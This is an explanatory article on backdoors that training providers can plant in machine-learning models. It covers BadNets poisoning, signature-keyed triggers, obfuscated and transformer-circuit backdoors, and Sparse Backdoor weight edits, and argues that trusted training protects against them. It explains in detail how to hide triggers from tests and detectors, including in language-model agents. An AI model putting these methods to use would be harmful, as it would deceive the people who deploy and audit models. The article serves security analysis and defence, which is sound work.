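# Does training on trusted compute and data protect a model from backdoors planted by a training provider?

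## What a training provider can change in a model

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs with a particular alteration, called the trigger. For example, a traffic-sign reader with a backdoor may recognise ordinary stop signs but report a speed limit when a stop sign has a yellow sticker on it. Backdoors matter most where one party trains a model and another relies on it. Many companies leave some or all of the training to an outside party, a training provider, because it takes costly machines and scarce skills. A dishonest provider can deliver a model that passes the usual tests and still be able to steer it afterwards.

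Since 2022, cryptographers have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient test can find certain backdoors planted by a training provider. The usual advice is therefore trusted training, in which the user controls the machines and the data. Whether that is enough depends on what else goes into a model and who supplies it.

### The inputs to training

A neural network computes its output through many steps of simple arithmetic, using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train the network, a program runs it on a small batch of examples, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeats. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) represent part of this process as a function R(W, Π, c; M). It takes the current weights W, an ordered sequence of examples Π, some hardware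 noise c, and the settings M, which include the model's design and the random seeds. It returns the updated weights.

To examine who can plant a backdoor, we can regroup these into five inputs: the data, the code with all its settings, the starting weights, the random numbers used in training, and the machine. The starting weights are either random or come from an earlier model. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) lists several parts of training that randomness affects, including the initial weights, the order of the examples, distortions of the examples that stretch a small dataset further, and operations inside the network such as dropout, which switches parts of it off during training.

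The machine counts as an input to training because the same computation can give slightly different numbers on different graphics processors. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that these differences can add up over a training run and produce different weights. A user who reruns an honest provider's training should therefore not expect identical weights, and a small mismatch does not by itself prove tampering.

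Whoever runs the training machine can swap the data, edit the code, replace the random numbers used in training, or discard the trained model and deliver different weights. The lecture notes *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026) list direct changes to the finished model among an attacker's options, along with changes to the data, the randomness and the algorithm.

### Renting, ordering and downloading

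A company that rents machines writes its own training program and sends it to a cloud provider along with the data. In the arrangement described in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025), the client specifies the training set, the procedure, the architecture (the layout of the network), settings such as the learning rate and, if it wishes, the starting weights. The provider is supposed to supply only the machine and, unless the client fixes it too, the randomness used in training. But the client sees only the weights that come back, so a dishonest provider can add as many doctored examples as it likes and change the procedure during training. According to the survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020), it can't change the architecture without the client noticing.

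A client who orders a trained model gives the provider more control than one who rents computing power. The client supplies a description of the task and usually the data. The provider chooses the code, the starting weights and the randomness, and runs the job on its own machines. The client then lacks the agreed procedure that a renter has, against which someone could check the run. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* when they discuss proofs of honest training. They say such proofs suit a provider of raw computing power, and that the case where the client is also buying expertise is considerably harder.

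The outsider controlled all five inputs to a downloaded model, and the user may know little about any of them. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the supplier of a finished model on a platform such as Hugging Face may have poisoned the data, changed the training or edited the weights directly. Many practitioners were already using third-party models a few years ago. In the survey of practitioners in *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), 48.1% said they took third-party models and trained them further on their own data, and only 24.3% said they used no third-party models.

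Someone other than the model's maker could also plant a backdoor by replacing the published file. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of finished models. They found 22 model pages with no checksum, a short fingerprint that lets users confirm they have the file the maker published. Another model had a checksum that did not match its file. They suspected an innocent update, but none of the 24 comments on that page mentioned the mismatch, so a malicious replacement might well have gone unnoticed too.

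### Why a test on held-out data is not enough

In all three arrangements, the client can easily check accuracy by running the model on examples held out of training. Goldwasser and colleagues show how little the client learns from this check with the example of a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier to a fictional company, Snoogle. The classifier approves or refuses a loan based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests it on held-out records and finds it as accurate as promised.

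Snoogle, however, has built a backdoor into the classifier. A tiny change to an application, such as in the last digits of the requested amount, makes the classifier approve it. Snoogle can now sell a "profile-cleaning" service to people the bank would otherwise refuse.

The held-out test misses the backdoor because it measures average behaviour on typical applications, which almost never contain the trigger. Suppose one ordinary application in a billion contains it by accident. A test on 10,000 records then has about one chance in 100,000 of including one, and a single wrong answer among 10,000 would pass for ordinary error anyway. A larger test set helps less than it seems to, since the provider can choose a rarer trigger. The bank could instead search for small changes that flip decisions, but it does not know which of the astronomically many possible changes to try.

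### BadNets

Concern about outsourced training dates to 2017, when Gu and colleagues showed that backdoored models are easy to make. In their setting, a user sends a trainer a network design and a training set, and accepts the trained model only if its accuracy on a private validation set reaches a target. The trainer may do anything that doesn't change the architecture. Gu and colleagues poisoned the training data. They copied some of the images, added a trigger to the copies, gave them the label the attacker wanted, and trained the model on the originals and copies together.

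The first experiment used images of handwritten digits, with one bright pixel in the corner as the trigger, and tested all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The backdoored networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the backdoor, and they gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of the images with the extra pixel.

The traffic-sign experiment was closer to a real product. Gu and colleagues used 8,612 images of American roads, with boxes marking the signs, to train detectors to distinguish stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The three triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. For each trigger, they trained a detector to report a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever the trigger was on it.

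| Result (%) | Honest detector | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, clean images | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Stop signs with trigger read as speed limits | not tested | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

The backdoored detectors would pass most acceptance tests based on average accuracy, and the flower version is even more accurate on average than the clean detector. However, the bomb version's accuracy on speed-limit signs was 12 points lower than the clean detector's. A careful client might have questioned that drop if it had a clean detector to compare with, but a client that outsources its training usually doesn't have one.

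In a cruder attack, Gu and colleagues trained three more detectors, one per trigger, to misclassify any sign with the trigger as a random wrong one. With the yellow square as the trigger, accuracy on signs with the trigger fell to 1.3%, compared with 82.0% on the same images for a detector without a backdoor. They also stuck a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. A backdoored detector classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. This is only one photograph, but it shows that a trigger added digitally to training images can work as a physical object.

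Validation misses these backdoors because the validation images contain no triggers. But the digit images have only 784 pixels, so a tester who thought to brighten them one at a time would soon find the trigger. In the traffic-sign detectors, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present. Anyone who learns about the yellow sticker can also use it to activate the backdoor.

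Weaknesses like these gave defenders something to look for. One defence, spectral signatures, searches for training examples whose activations inside the network differ from the rest. Another, Neural Cleanse, tries to reconstruct the smallest change that makes the model assign inputs to a given class. Attackers then developed triggers that warp the whole image imperceptibly, or that leave no separate cluster inside the network. This cycle has continued, and Jia and colleagues report that a provider can evade Neural Cleanse just by lowering the learning rate while it trains on the poisoned examples. Neither side offered a formal guarantee, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes, and a backdoor was called "undetectable" if it evaded the detectors available that year.

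### What "undetectable" means

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues replaced this loose usage with definitions. The definitions concern a classifier that answers −1 or +1 and whose labelled examples come from a distribution D. They use three efficient algorithms, meaning that the running time of each is at most polynomial in a security parameter n.

- Train draws examples from D and returns a classifier h. This is the honest procedure.
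- Backdoor also draws examples from D, but returns a classifier g together with a backdoor key k, the secret information needed to make working triggers.
- Activate takes an input x and the key k, and returns an altered input x′.

The pair (Backdoor, Activate) is a backdoor with bound γ if, for every input x that it is meant to cover, ‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and g(x′) = −g(x). The holder of the key can therefore flip the classifier's answer by changing the input by at most γ. In the bank's case, h is the classifier that an honest company would have delivered, g is Snoogle's, and Activate is the profile-cleaning service.

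Undetectability compares g with h. Let A be any efficient test that outputs 1 for "backdoored" and 0 for "clean". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such A and every distribution D, the difference

|Pr[A outputs 1 on g] − Pr[A outputs 1 on h]|

is negligible, which means that as n grows it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n. A test that cries "backdoored" at Snoogle's model must then cry it almost exactly as often at honest ones.

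The two main versions of undetectability differ in what the detection algorithm A can access. For a black-box undetectable backdoor, A can only send the model inputs and read its answers. For a white-box undetectable one, A receives the complete model, including its weights. The white-box guarantee is much stronger, because a backdoor can be impossible to find through queries and still be obvious to anyone who inspects the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues built both kinds, using digital signatures for the black-box backdoor and tampering with the randomness used in training for the white-box ones.

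The definitions imply that g is about as accurate as h, since otherwise a simple accuracy test would tell them apart. The guarantee concerns growing n, so it does not by itself establish that a backdoor in a particular small network is undetectable. It also covers only efficient tests, so a test with unlimited computing time might still find the backdoor. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) removes the restriction to efficient tests for one class of networks, where the honest and the backdoored weights follow nearly the same probability distribution.

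### Backdoors and adversarial examples

An attacker can also exploit mistakes made by a classifier that has no backdoor. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a model misclassify it. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues give a geometric reason to expect such examples. If inputs are random strings of d bits and a classifier errs on 1% of them, almost every input is within roughly √d bit-flips of an input it misclassifies. For a million bits, that is on the order of a thousand flips.

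A planted backdoor can work with much smaller changes to the input than an ordinary adversarial example needs. Goldwasser and colleagues describe backdoors that need changes of size about d^ε for an input of d bits, where the attacker can choose ε as small as it likes. With ε = 1/4 and a million bits, that is around 30, leaving constants aside. They also show that a provider can add a backdoor to a training method that otherwise produces models with no adversarial examples, and that the backdoored model looks just like the robust original. They stress that anyone can in principle search for an ordinary adversarial example, whereas triggering the backdoor requires a key held by the provider and those it shares the key with.

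That last difference does not follow from the definition of a backdoor alone. Suppose that Train already produces classifiers so fragile that a quick search finds a misclassified neighbour for any input. Then Backdoor could be Train itself, the "key" could be a copy of the model, and Activate could be the search. All the conditions hold, and the backdoor is perfectly undetectable because nobody planted anything. Goldwasser and colleagues rule out part of this with a separate property, non-replicability, which requires that seeing many inputs with working triggers not help anyone without the key to produce a new one. Bogdanov and colleagues argue for also measuring how much the key helps, by comparing its holder's adversarial examples with the best that an efficient attacker can find without it. By that measure, they say, one of the white-box constructions of 2022 gives its planter no advantage,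 because an outsider can do better.

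## Backdoors that answer only to a secret key

Anyone who has seen the yellow sticker that triggers the BadNets backdoor can use it, but only the holder of a secret key can make working triggers for a keyed backdoor. Watermark designers have built the same mechanism as attackers, because a company that wants to prove it owns a stolen model needs a response that only it can produce on demand.

### Marking a model as one's own

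Suppose a company suspects that a competitor's online service runs a stolen copy of its classifier. It can only send queries to the service, so it needs queries that its own model answers in a way no independently trained model would. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), Adi, Baum and colleagues proposed creating such queries by backdooring one's own model. The owner picks unusual images, such as pictures unrelated to the task, gives them wrong labels, and trains the model to reproduce those labels. With 100 such images and ten classes, an unrelated model would match about ten of the labels by chance, so a service that matches all 100 is almost certainly running the owner's model. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) lists this method as one of the first two watermarks of its kind.

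The dishonest trainer in BadNets also trained a network on wrong labels. An owner plants a watermark as evidence and will eventually show the marked images to a court or an auditor, whereas an attacker plants a backdoor to control the model and keeps the marked images secret. This difference matters for outsourced training because a client who lets the provider watermark a model has no simple way to check that the watermark is the only hidden behaviour.

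Anyone who gets hold of a fixed set of marked images can still use it to trigger the behaviour, so both sides turned to cryptography to tie the behaviour to a secret key.

### A signature as the trigger

A digital signature scheme uses a secret signing key sk and a public verification key vk. Sign(m, sk) produces a signature on a message m, and Verify(m, σ, vk) checks whether σ is a valid signature on m. The scheme is secure if nobody without sk can efficiently forge a valid signature.

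Goldwasser and colleagues used such a scheme to turn any classifier h into a backdoored classifier g:

1. The attacker generates sk and vk, keeps sk as the backdoor key and builds vk into the model.
2. The model reads each input x as a pair (m, z). The part z consists of places whose exact values hardly matter, such as the lowest-order bits of some pixels, and m is everything else.
3. The model computes the ordinary answer h(x) and, in parallel, runs Verify(m, z, vk).
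4. If the signature is invalid, the model returns h(x). If it is valid, the model returns the opposite answer, or any other answer the attacker has chosen.

To trigger the backdoor, the key holder computes σ = Sign(m, sk) and writes it into z, which gives x′ = (m, σ). The values in z barely affect h's output, so h normally gives the same answer on x′ as on x, and the switch in step 4 reverses that answer.

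The attacker can do this without training data and without running the training. Anyone who handles the finished model before the client receives it could attach the circuit.

The input must be large enough to hold a signature. Ed25519, a common scheme, produces 64-byte signatures. In the bank example, the last three digits of a loan amount have only 1,000 possible values, so the bank could try them all. Snoogle would have to hide its signature in a larger part of the input, such as a scanned payslip attached to the application.

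### Why queries do not find it

The classifiers g and h give different answers only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so finding such an input is as hard as forging a signature. Suppose some efficient search finds, with probability p, an x where g(x) ≠ h(x). A forger who knows only vk could take any classifier h, attach the checking circuit to make g, and run the search. If the search succeeds, it returns x = (m, z), where z is a valid signature on m. The forger therefore succeeds with probability p, so p must be negligible if the signature scheme is secure.

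The same reasoning applies to tests meant only to detect whether a backdoor exists. If none of a test's queries contains a valid signature, g and h return identical answers, so the test does no better than guessing. If any single forgery attempt succeeds with probability at most ε, a test that makes q queries has an advantage of at most qε. With ε = 2⁻¹²⁸ and a billion queries, that is less than 2⁻⁹⁸. Snoogle's model will also get exactly the same score as the honest one on the bank's held-out test, unless a test record happens to contain a valid signature.

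Because the forger in this argument built g and knew everything in it, including vk, the argument also applies to someone who has read the whole model. Such a person can see that the model checks signatures but can't produce an input that passes the check. If the bank's engineers found the circuit, they would know that Snoogle had planted a backdoor but be unable to demonstrate a wrongly approved loan.

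### Why triggered inputs do not help to make new ones

Suppose the bank collects a thousand "cleaned" applications, or even buys them from Snoogle for applicants of its own choosing. Each contains a message and a valid signature on that message. The bank can resubmit any of them unchanged, but a new applicant's data make a new message, which needs a new signature. Signature schemes are designed to prevent forgery even by someone who has already obtained signatures on other messages of their choice.

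Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. Ngo and colleagues state it assuming the signature scheme is strongly unforgeable, which rules out even a new signature on a message that has already been signed. Ordinary unforgeability would leave a small gap, because someone might alter a signature into a different valid one on the same message and so obtain a triggered input that the key holder never made.

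The proof compares two adversaries. The first sees many triggered inputs for the real model and then outputs a new input. The second sees none, but it generates its own key pair, replaces the model's verification key vk with its own, and signs as many inputs as it likes. It can then run the first adversary on this altered model and supply it with triggered inputs. In either case, the final output contains a valid new signature with only negligible probability, because producing one would require forging it. If the output still fools the model, the error comes from the underlying classifier, and the output is an ordinary adversarial example that the second adversary could find without the provider's help.

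### The same circuit as attack and watermark

Ngo and colleagues built the signature check for image classifiers and used it for both purposes. They tested it with ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes, and on the much larger ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

To trigger the backdoor, the attacker writes a message and a signature into the lowest-order bits of the pixels in two fixed rectangles of the image. The message contains the image's true label and a text the attacker chooses. If the signature is valid, the circuit swaps the score of the predicted class with that of the class numbered one below the true label, so the model gives a wrong answer. The changes to the image are too small to see, and a clean network's accuracy was 92.26% on the original CIFAR-10 images and 92.29% on the altered ones.

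The watermark uses 100 images of handwritten digits, each with a new label derived from a secret key. The owner signs every image and gives an auditor the images, labels and signatures. The circuit returns the new labels only when it receives a valid signature.

| Result (%) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 92.3 | 80.1 |
| Accuracy with the attacker's valid signature | 0.8 | 1.0 |
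| Watermark labels matched without valid signatures | 14 | 0 |
| Watermark labels matched with valid signatures | 100 | 100 |

They also reversed the switch so that the model gives its real answers only to users with a valid key. Without one, accuracy fell to 9.9% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, no better than guessing. In another variant, each of 100 customers receives a copy with its own set of watermark labels, so that the owner can trace a leaked copy. Each copy matched all of its own labels and at most 23% of any other customer's on CIFAR-10, or 2% on ImageNet.

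The circuit slows the model down considerably. Ngo and colleagues report that extracting the message and signature took up to 25.8 times as long as ResNet-18 needs to classify an image. They measured this maximum on ImageNet with Dilithium2, a scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, whose 2,420-byte signatures don't fit into a CIFAR-10 image. The relative slowdown was smaller for larger networks, and they suggest running the decoding in parallel. Still, their algorithm checks every input for a signature, so a client who timed the model might become suspicious even though its answers reveal nothing, and the definition of black-box undetectability covers only the answers.

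The trigger is also fragile, and one misplaced pixel disables it. The attack depends on images reaching the model unprocessed, because resizing or compressing an image would usually destroy a signature stored in its lowest-order bits.

A more serious gap between the theorem and the experiment is that the image attack, as described, doesn't tie the signature to a particular image. Non-replicability holds if the signature covers the rest of the input, so that it can't be moved to a different one. The attack signs only a text and a label, then stamps this message and its signature on the image. Someone with one triggered image could therefore copy the message and signature to another image, where the signature would still be valid. Signing a digest of the remaining pixels would prevent this.

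### A watermark for agents

*LoRo-Mark* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools. It addresses the case where a company resells another company's agent under its own name and edits the displayed steps to hide their origin.

The owner checks for this by sending a request that looks ordinary, such as a booking with a budget and a date. The values in the request encode a tag from a message authentication code, which resembles a signature except that the same secret key makes and checks the tag. Software around the language model checks the tag before the model runs. If the tag is valid, the agent enters a branch in which its choices of behaviour encode a copyright message. A choice among eight possible behaviours, for instance, conveys three bits. The agent repeats the message several times so that the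 owner can still recover it if some steps are changed or cut.

Zou and colleagues call their watermark lossless because ordinary users can't tell the marked agent from the original. Formally, no efficient test without the key can distinguish the two with an advantage greater than the chance of forging a tag. This is the same property as black-box undetectability. It guarantees to an agent's owner that the watermark does no harm in normal use, but it also means that a dishonest provider's client can't find the backdoor with any feasible number of queries.

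The design has two weaknesses that a full signature avoids. The running agent must contain the secret key to check tags, so anyone who can read its code can make triggers. A budget and a date also hold few bits. Zou and colleagues allow for shortening the tag to fit, but a random request passes an ℓ-bit check with probability 2⁻ˡ, or about one in a million for 20 bits.

### Hiding the checking circuit

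A backdoor that relies on a signature check is black-box undetectable but not white-box undetectable, because a client who inspects the model can find the check. In Ngo and colleagues' version, the check is a separate block beside the network, and a switch selects which of the two supplies the answer. An attacker could translate the block into neurons and weights, but the verification logic would still stand out from the rest of the network. Researchers have since tried two ways of building the cryptography more deeply into the model.

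Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues described a way to plant an undetectable backdoor using indistinguishability obfuscation in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024). An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it computes the same function but becomes unreadable. If two programs of equal size give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. A clean model and a backdoored one give different outputs on some inputs, so obfuscation alone is not enough to hide the backdoor. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026), the construction converts the network into a Boolean circuit (logic gates that work on bits), hides the backdoor there with further cryptographic tools, and converts the result back into a network.

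This construction achieves white-box undetectability, but it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes as still impractical. Eggen and colleagues note that nobody has demonstrated the construction on a real architecture. A client who ordered an ordinary network would also have reason to ask why the provider had obfuscated it. The guarantee is most useful to an attacker when honest providers obfuscate their models too, perhaps to protect trade secrets.

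In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues took a less demanding approach. They compiled cryptographic functions into modules of a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. Even an efficient adversary who can read all the weights can't find an input that triggers the backdoor. But the construction gives up full white-box undetectability, as Eggen and colleagues point out. An inspector may be able to recognise that the model contains something odd without finding out what it does. That could be enough for a client deciding whether to accept the model, but not for one who has to prove what the provider did.

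### Hiding a direction in the weights

An attacker could avoid adding a visible circuit by changing only weights the network already has. Goldwasser and colleagues did this in 2022 by tampering with the random draws that set one layer of weights in small networks. Two attacks from May 2026 apply the idea to the kinds of image classifiers people use in practice.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes an attack called Sparse Backdoor, which starts from a finished, clean classifier. The classifier's encoder turns an image into a feature vector of d numbers, and one or more fully connected layers turn this vector into a score for each class. In these layers, each output neuron j has a column of weights wⱼ, and its value depends on the inner product ⟨wⱼ, x⟩, where x is the layer's input. The attack changes some of these columns and leaves the encoder unchanged.

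The attacker chooses a secret direction s, a vector of length 1 in which only k of the d entries are non-zero. Because most entries are zero, the direction is called sparse. Each chosen column becomes

w̃ⱼ = wⱼ + ηⱼ + ξⱼs.

Here ηⱼ is random noise whose entries are drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance τ². The coefficient ξⱼ is a random number with variance σ² that determines how strongly neuron j responds to the secret direction.

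Suppose a trigger moves the feature vector from x to x + βs. The value of neuron j then changes by about βξⱼ, because s has length 1 and is nearly perpendicular to the original column. The noise adds a smaller random change. Ordinary feature vectors have only a small component along s, so the term ξⱼs should hardly affect them. In the last layer, the attacker gives the largest coefficient to the class it wants, so that class's score rises the most when the trigger is present. If there are several fully connected layers, the neurons with the largest positive coefficients in one layer define the secret direction for the next, which carries the signal through the network.

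The attacker then uses gradient descent, the same method that trains networks, to search for a single pattern that produces the shift along s and can be added to any image. The attacker limits the change to 24 brightness steps out of 255 per pixel.

That makes the trigger much easier to steal than a signature. Someone who obtained a triggered image and its original could subtract the original from the triggered image and add the difference to other images. Even if the backdoor key is very hard to recover from the weights, the attacker reveals a little of it each time they use the backdoor.

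### The reduction from Sparse PCA

The proof that the change is hard to detect rests on a statistical problem called Sparse PCA. A tester receives t random vectors with d entries each and has to decide between two cases:

- All vectors come from the standard normal distribution N(0, I), which has variance 1 in every direction.
- All vectors come from N(0, I + θvvᵀ), which has variance 1 + θ along one secret sparse direction v and variance 1 in every direction perpendicular to it.

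A tester who knew v could distinguish the two cases by measuring the variance along it. Without v, the tester has to search for it. With d = 512 and k = 22, there are more than 10³⁸ ways to place the non-zero entries, but this doesn't prove that the task is hard, because there are faster methods than trying them all. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the two cases with a constant advantage if k is at most about √d and θ grows more slowly than k√(log d / t). It is supported by another conjecture, that no efficient algorithm can detect a small group of mutually connected nodes hidden in a large random graph.

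The reduction shows that a good backdoor detector would solve this problem. Take the t vectors yⱼ from a Sparse PCA problem and use them to alter t columns of a clean network:

ŵⱼ = wⱼ + τyⱼ.

If the vectors are standard normal, the result is the clean network with ordinary noise added. If they have the extra variance, the altered columns have covariance τ²I + τ²θssᵀ, with s in place of v. Setting θ = σ²/τ² gives these columns exactly the same distribution as Sparse Backdoor's. Someone could therefore solve Sparse PCA by running the detector on the altered network. For several layers, the proof replaces clean layers with backdoored ones one at a time and adds up the detector's advantage at each step.

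This guarantee is weaker than the one for signatures. Any efficient detector's advantage tends to zero as d grows, but it may shrink slowly, for example like 1/log d, so it need not be negligible. A guarantee of negligible advantage is ruled out because the known algorithms for Sparse PCA are slow but not prohibitively slow.

### Clean weights or weights with noise

The 2022 definitions compare a backdoored model with an honestly trained one. The proof for Sparse Backdoor instead compares it with a clean model that has the added noise ηⱼ but no secret direction. This change is necessary because nobody has a formula for the distribution of weights that ordinary training produces, so there is no known distribution in which to hide the backdoor.

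*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* defends the choice by arguing that the noisy model is clean. Noise that is small compared with the gap between the model's top two scores doesn't change its answer, so a detector that flagged the noisy model would be raising a false alarm. In tests on nine combinations of networks and datasets, the original and noisy models agreed on 97.2% to almost 100% of images.

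Eggen and colleagues object that weights with this noise added no longer follow a naturally occurring distribution. This matters to a client because honest providers normally have no reason to add noise to particular columns of a finished network. The proof does not rule out a test that recognises the noise. A client with such a test could reject every model that failed it, and would lose little by occasionally rejecting a harmless noisy model.

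A user who holds the original weights can detect tampering by comparing them with the copy they were given. This works when an attacker backdoors a well-known public model and uploads it again, but not when the provider trained the model and never gave the client a clean version.

A user who has the original weights can probably tell that the changes are not just random noise. For ResNet-18, d is 512, k is 22 and the attack changes ten columns when there are ten classes. The expression k√(log d / t) is then about 17, and the assumption requires θ to become small relative to this expression as networks grow. In the experiments, θ was between 419 and 1,164 times k, or roughly 9,200 to 25,600. At those values, the planted part of a typical column is four to seven times as long as the noise vector that is supposed to mask it. After subtracting the original weights, the user would find ten differences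 that lie almost along one line, which random noise would not produce.

The paper responds that θ/k did not increase with d across its three networks, which is compatible with the condition holding for large d. Even if it does hold there, the theorem does not apply to these three networks when a tester knows the original weights. This leaves open whether a tester without those weights could find the direction, and in the experiments three published detectors did little better than chance.

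### How often Sparse Backdoor works

The experiments used a small convolutional network (ConvNet), ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT). The datasets were CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The results are averages over ten runs.

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy with backdoor (%) | Loss (points) | Attack success (%) | Same trigger on clean model (%) |
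|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 80.2 | 74.1 | 6.1 | 99.5 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 8.5 | 93.5 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 97.5 | 97.3 | 0.2 | 99.6 | 18.6 |
| SVHN, ConvNet | 91.1 | 85.2 | 5.9 | 75.5 | 28.6 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 9.1 | 80.4 | 0.9 |
| SVHN, ViT | 96.9 | 95.5 | 1.4 | 95.5 | 0.4 |
| GTSRB, ConvNet | 88.7 | 80.8 | 7.9 | 75.0 | 11.6 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 7.0 | 60.8 | 2.8 |
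| GTSRB, ViT | 98.0 | 97.6 | 0.4 | 70.8 | 1.2 |

The abstract gives the loss of accuracy as 1.5 to 8 points and the introduction as 1.5 to 8.5, but the measured losses range from 0.2 to 9.1 points. The size of the loss matters to an attacker whose model has to pass an acceptance test. The vision transformer's loss is small enough to escape notice, but the other two networks lose at least 5.9 points, and a client who knew what accuracy to expect might well reject them.

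Success on the traffic signs also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 points. An attacker can reduce the risk of a weak backdoor by testing several directions and planting the best one. The same trigger rarely fools the clean model (last column of the table), so the attack's success comes mostly from the planted weights.

In all these experiments, the attack used a refinement that the basic proof does not describe. Images may hardly move the feature vector along a purely random direction, so the attacker first searches for the directions in which a trigger moves it most. The attacker then rotates the coordinate system so that the chosen direction becomes sparse. Rotation doesn't make Sparse PCA easier, because standard normal noise has the same distribution after any rotation. But the direction now depends on the encoder, which a defender can study, and on the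 search for a trigger. The paper argues that different random starts of the search lead to unpredictable directions, which is plausible but a weaker guarantee than drawing the direction at random.

The attack needs a classifier that ends in fully connected layers, and the experiments used only images. Nobody knows yet whether an attacker could find equally good triggers for text or speech.

### Using directions the network has learned

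Eggen and colleagues observe that if a network can tell two classes apart, such as deer and horses, its latent space (the space of its internal activations) contains a direction that leads from one to the other. They strengthen this existing direction instead of planting a random one.

The attacker adds an extra layer just before the output layer and trains the network normally. The attacker then collects this layer's activations for a source class and a target class, and fits a linear classifier to separate them. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary points from one class to the other. The attacker sets all but the largest entries of this vector to zero and scales it to length 1 to get the secret direction ν.

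Next, the attacker computes a matrix L that satisfies LLᵀ = σ²I + θννᵀ, where σ² is now the variance of the layer's trained weights W, and replaces W with LW/σ. If the weights in W were independent and normally distributed, the new weights would have exactly the extra variance along ν that the Sparse PCA problem describes. Trained weights are not independent, so the match is only approximate. Finally, the attacker merges the extra layer into the output layer by multiplying the two weight matrices. The network then has its original architecture, and only the output layer differs from the clean version.

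To make the trigger, the attacker searches for a change to the input that pushes the activations along ν. This takes at most 500 images from the source class. As with Sparse Backdoor, the trigger is a fixed pattern that someone could copy from triggered images.

Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that for suitable values of θ no practical test can tell weights with this backdoor from clean ones. Their reason is that ordinary training already produces many strong directions in the weights. They can't yet say which values of θ are suitable. The 2022 proof doesn't apply because it requires a random direction, and here a defender could estimate the direction from the classes themselves. They also assume that the defender has no clean model to compare with and lacks the data, computing power or expertise to train one. That describes many clients of training providers, though not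 one who can repeat part of the training.

They tested 16 pairs of source and target classes on ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, using CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images. With the triggers, the models classified between 85% and 100% of source images as the target class. Accuracy on clean images fell by up to 9 points for ResNet-18 and up to 3 for the vision transformer.

These success rates are less impressive because the same triggers often worked on clean networks, which lack the planted change. Their success rates there ranged from 0% to 96%, and were above 50% in nine of the 16 pairs. For one pair of blood cell types, the backdoor raised the success rate on the vision transformer from 0% to 89%. In five other pairs, it added at most 11 percentage points. Bogdanov and colleagues propose judging a backdoor by how much the key helps, and by that measure the backdoors in these five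 pairs are little more than adversarial examples.

Eggen and colleagues conclude more broadly that every trained network contains such channels and an attacker need only identify them. If they are right, even a network trained entirely under the user's control would contain them. Someone who obtained its weights could look for triggers without having planted anything. The success rates on clean networks give a rough idea of how well that might work, but they probably understate it, since this attacker would design the triggers for the clean network itself.

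## Why training the model yourself keeps the provider out

For any keyed backdoor to work, the model must contain something that matches a secret the attacker holds. In the signature backdoor, this is the verification key, and in Sparse Backdoor, it is the secret direction added to the weights. A provider with no influence on the model can't create that match, however good its cryptography is.

### The independence argument

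Let K stand for the secrets that the provider has generated, including any backdoor key. Training is a procedure T that turns its inputs into finished weights W:

W = T(data, code, starting weights, random coins, machine).

The random coins are the random numbers that training uses. Suppose the user runs T and K has no influence on any of the five inputs, so that together they are statistically independent of K. Then W is also independent of K, because a computation can't make its output depend on a secret that its inputs are independent of.

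This makes the key useless. Suppose the provider uses K to alter an input and hopes that the model will misclassify the result. A stranger could generate a fake key K′ by the same method and alter the input with that. The pairs (W, K) and (W, K′) have the same probability distribution, so

Pr[a trigger made with K fools W] = Pr[a trigger made with K′ fools W].

If the bank trains its own loan classifier, Snoogle can still write a valid signature into a scanned payslip. But the bank's model has no verification key to check it with, so the signature has no more effect than any other 64 bytes of noise.

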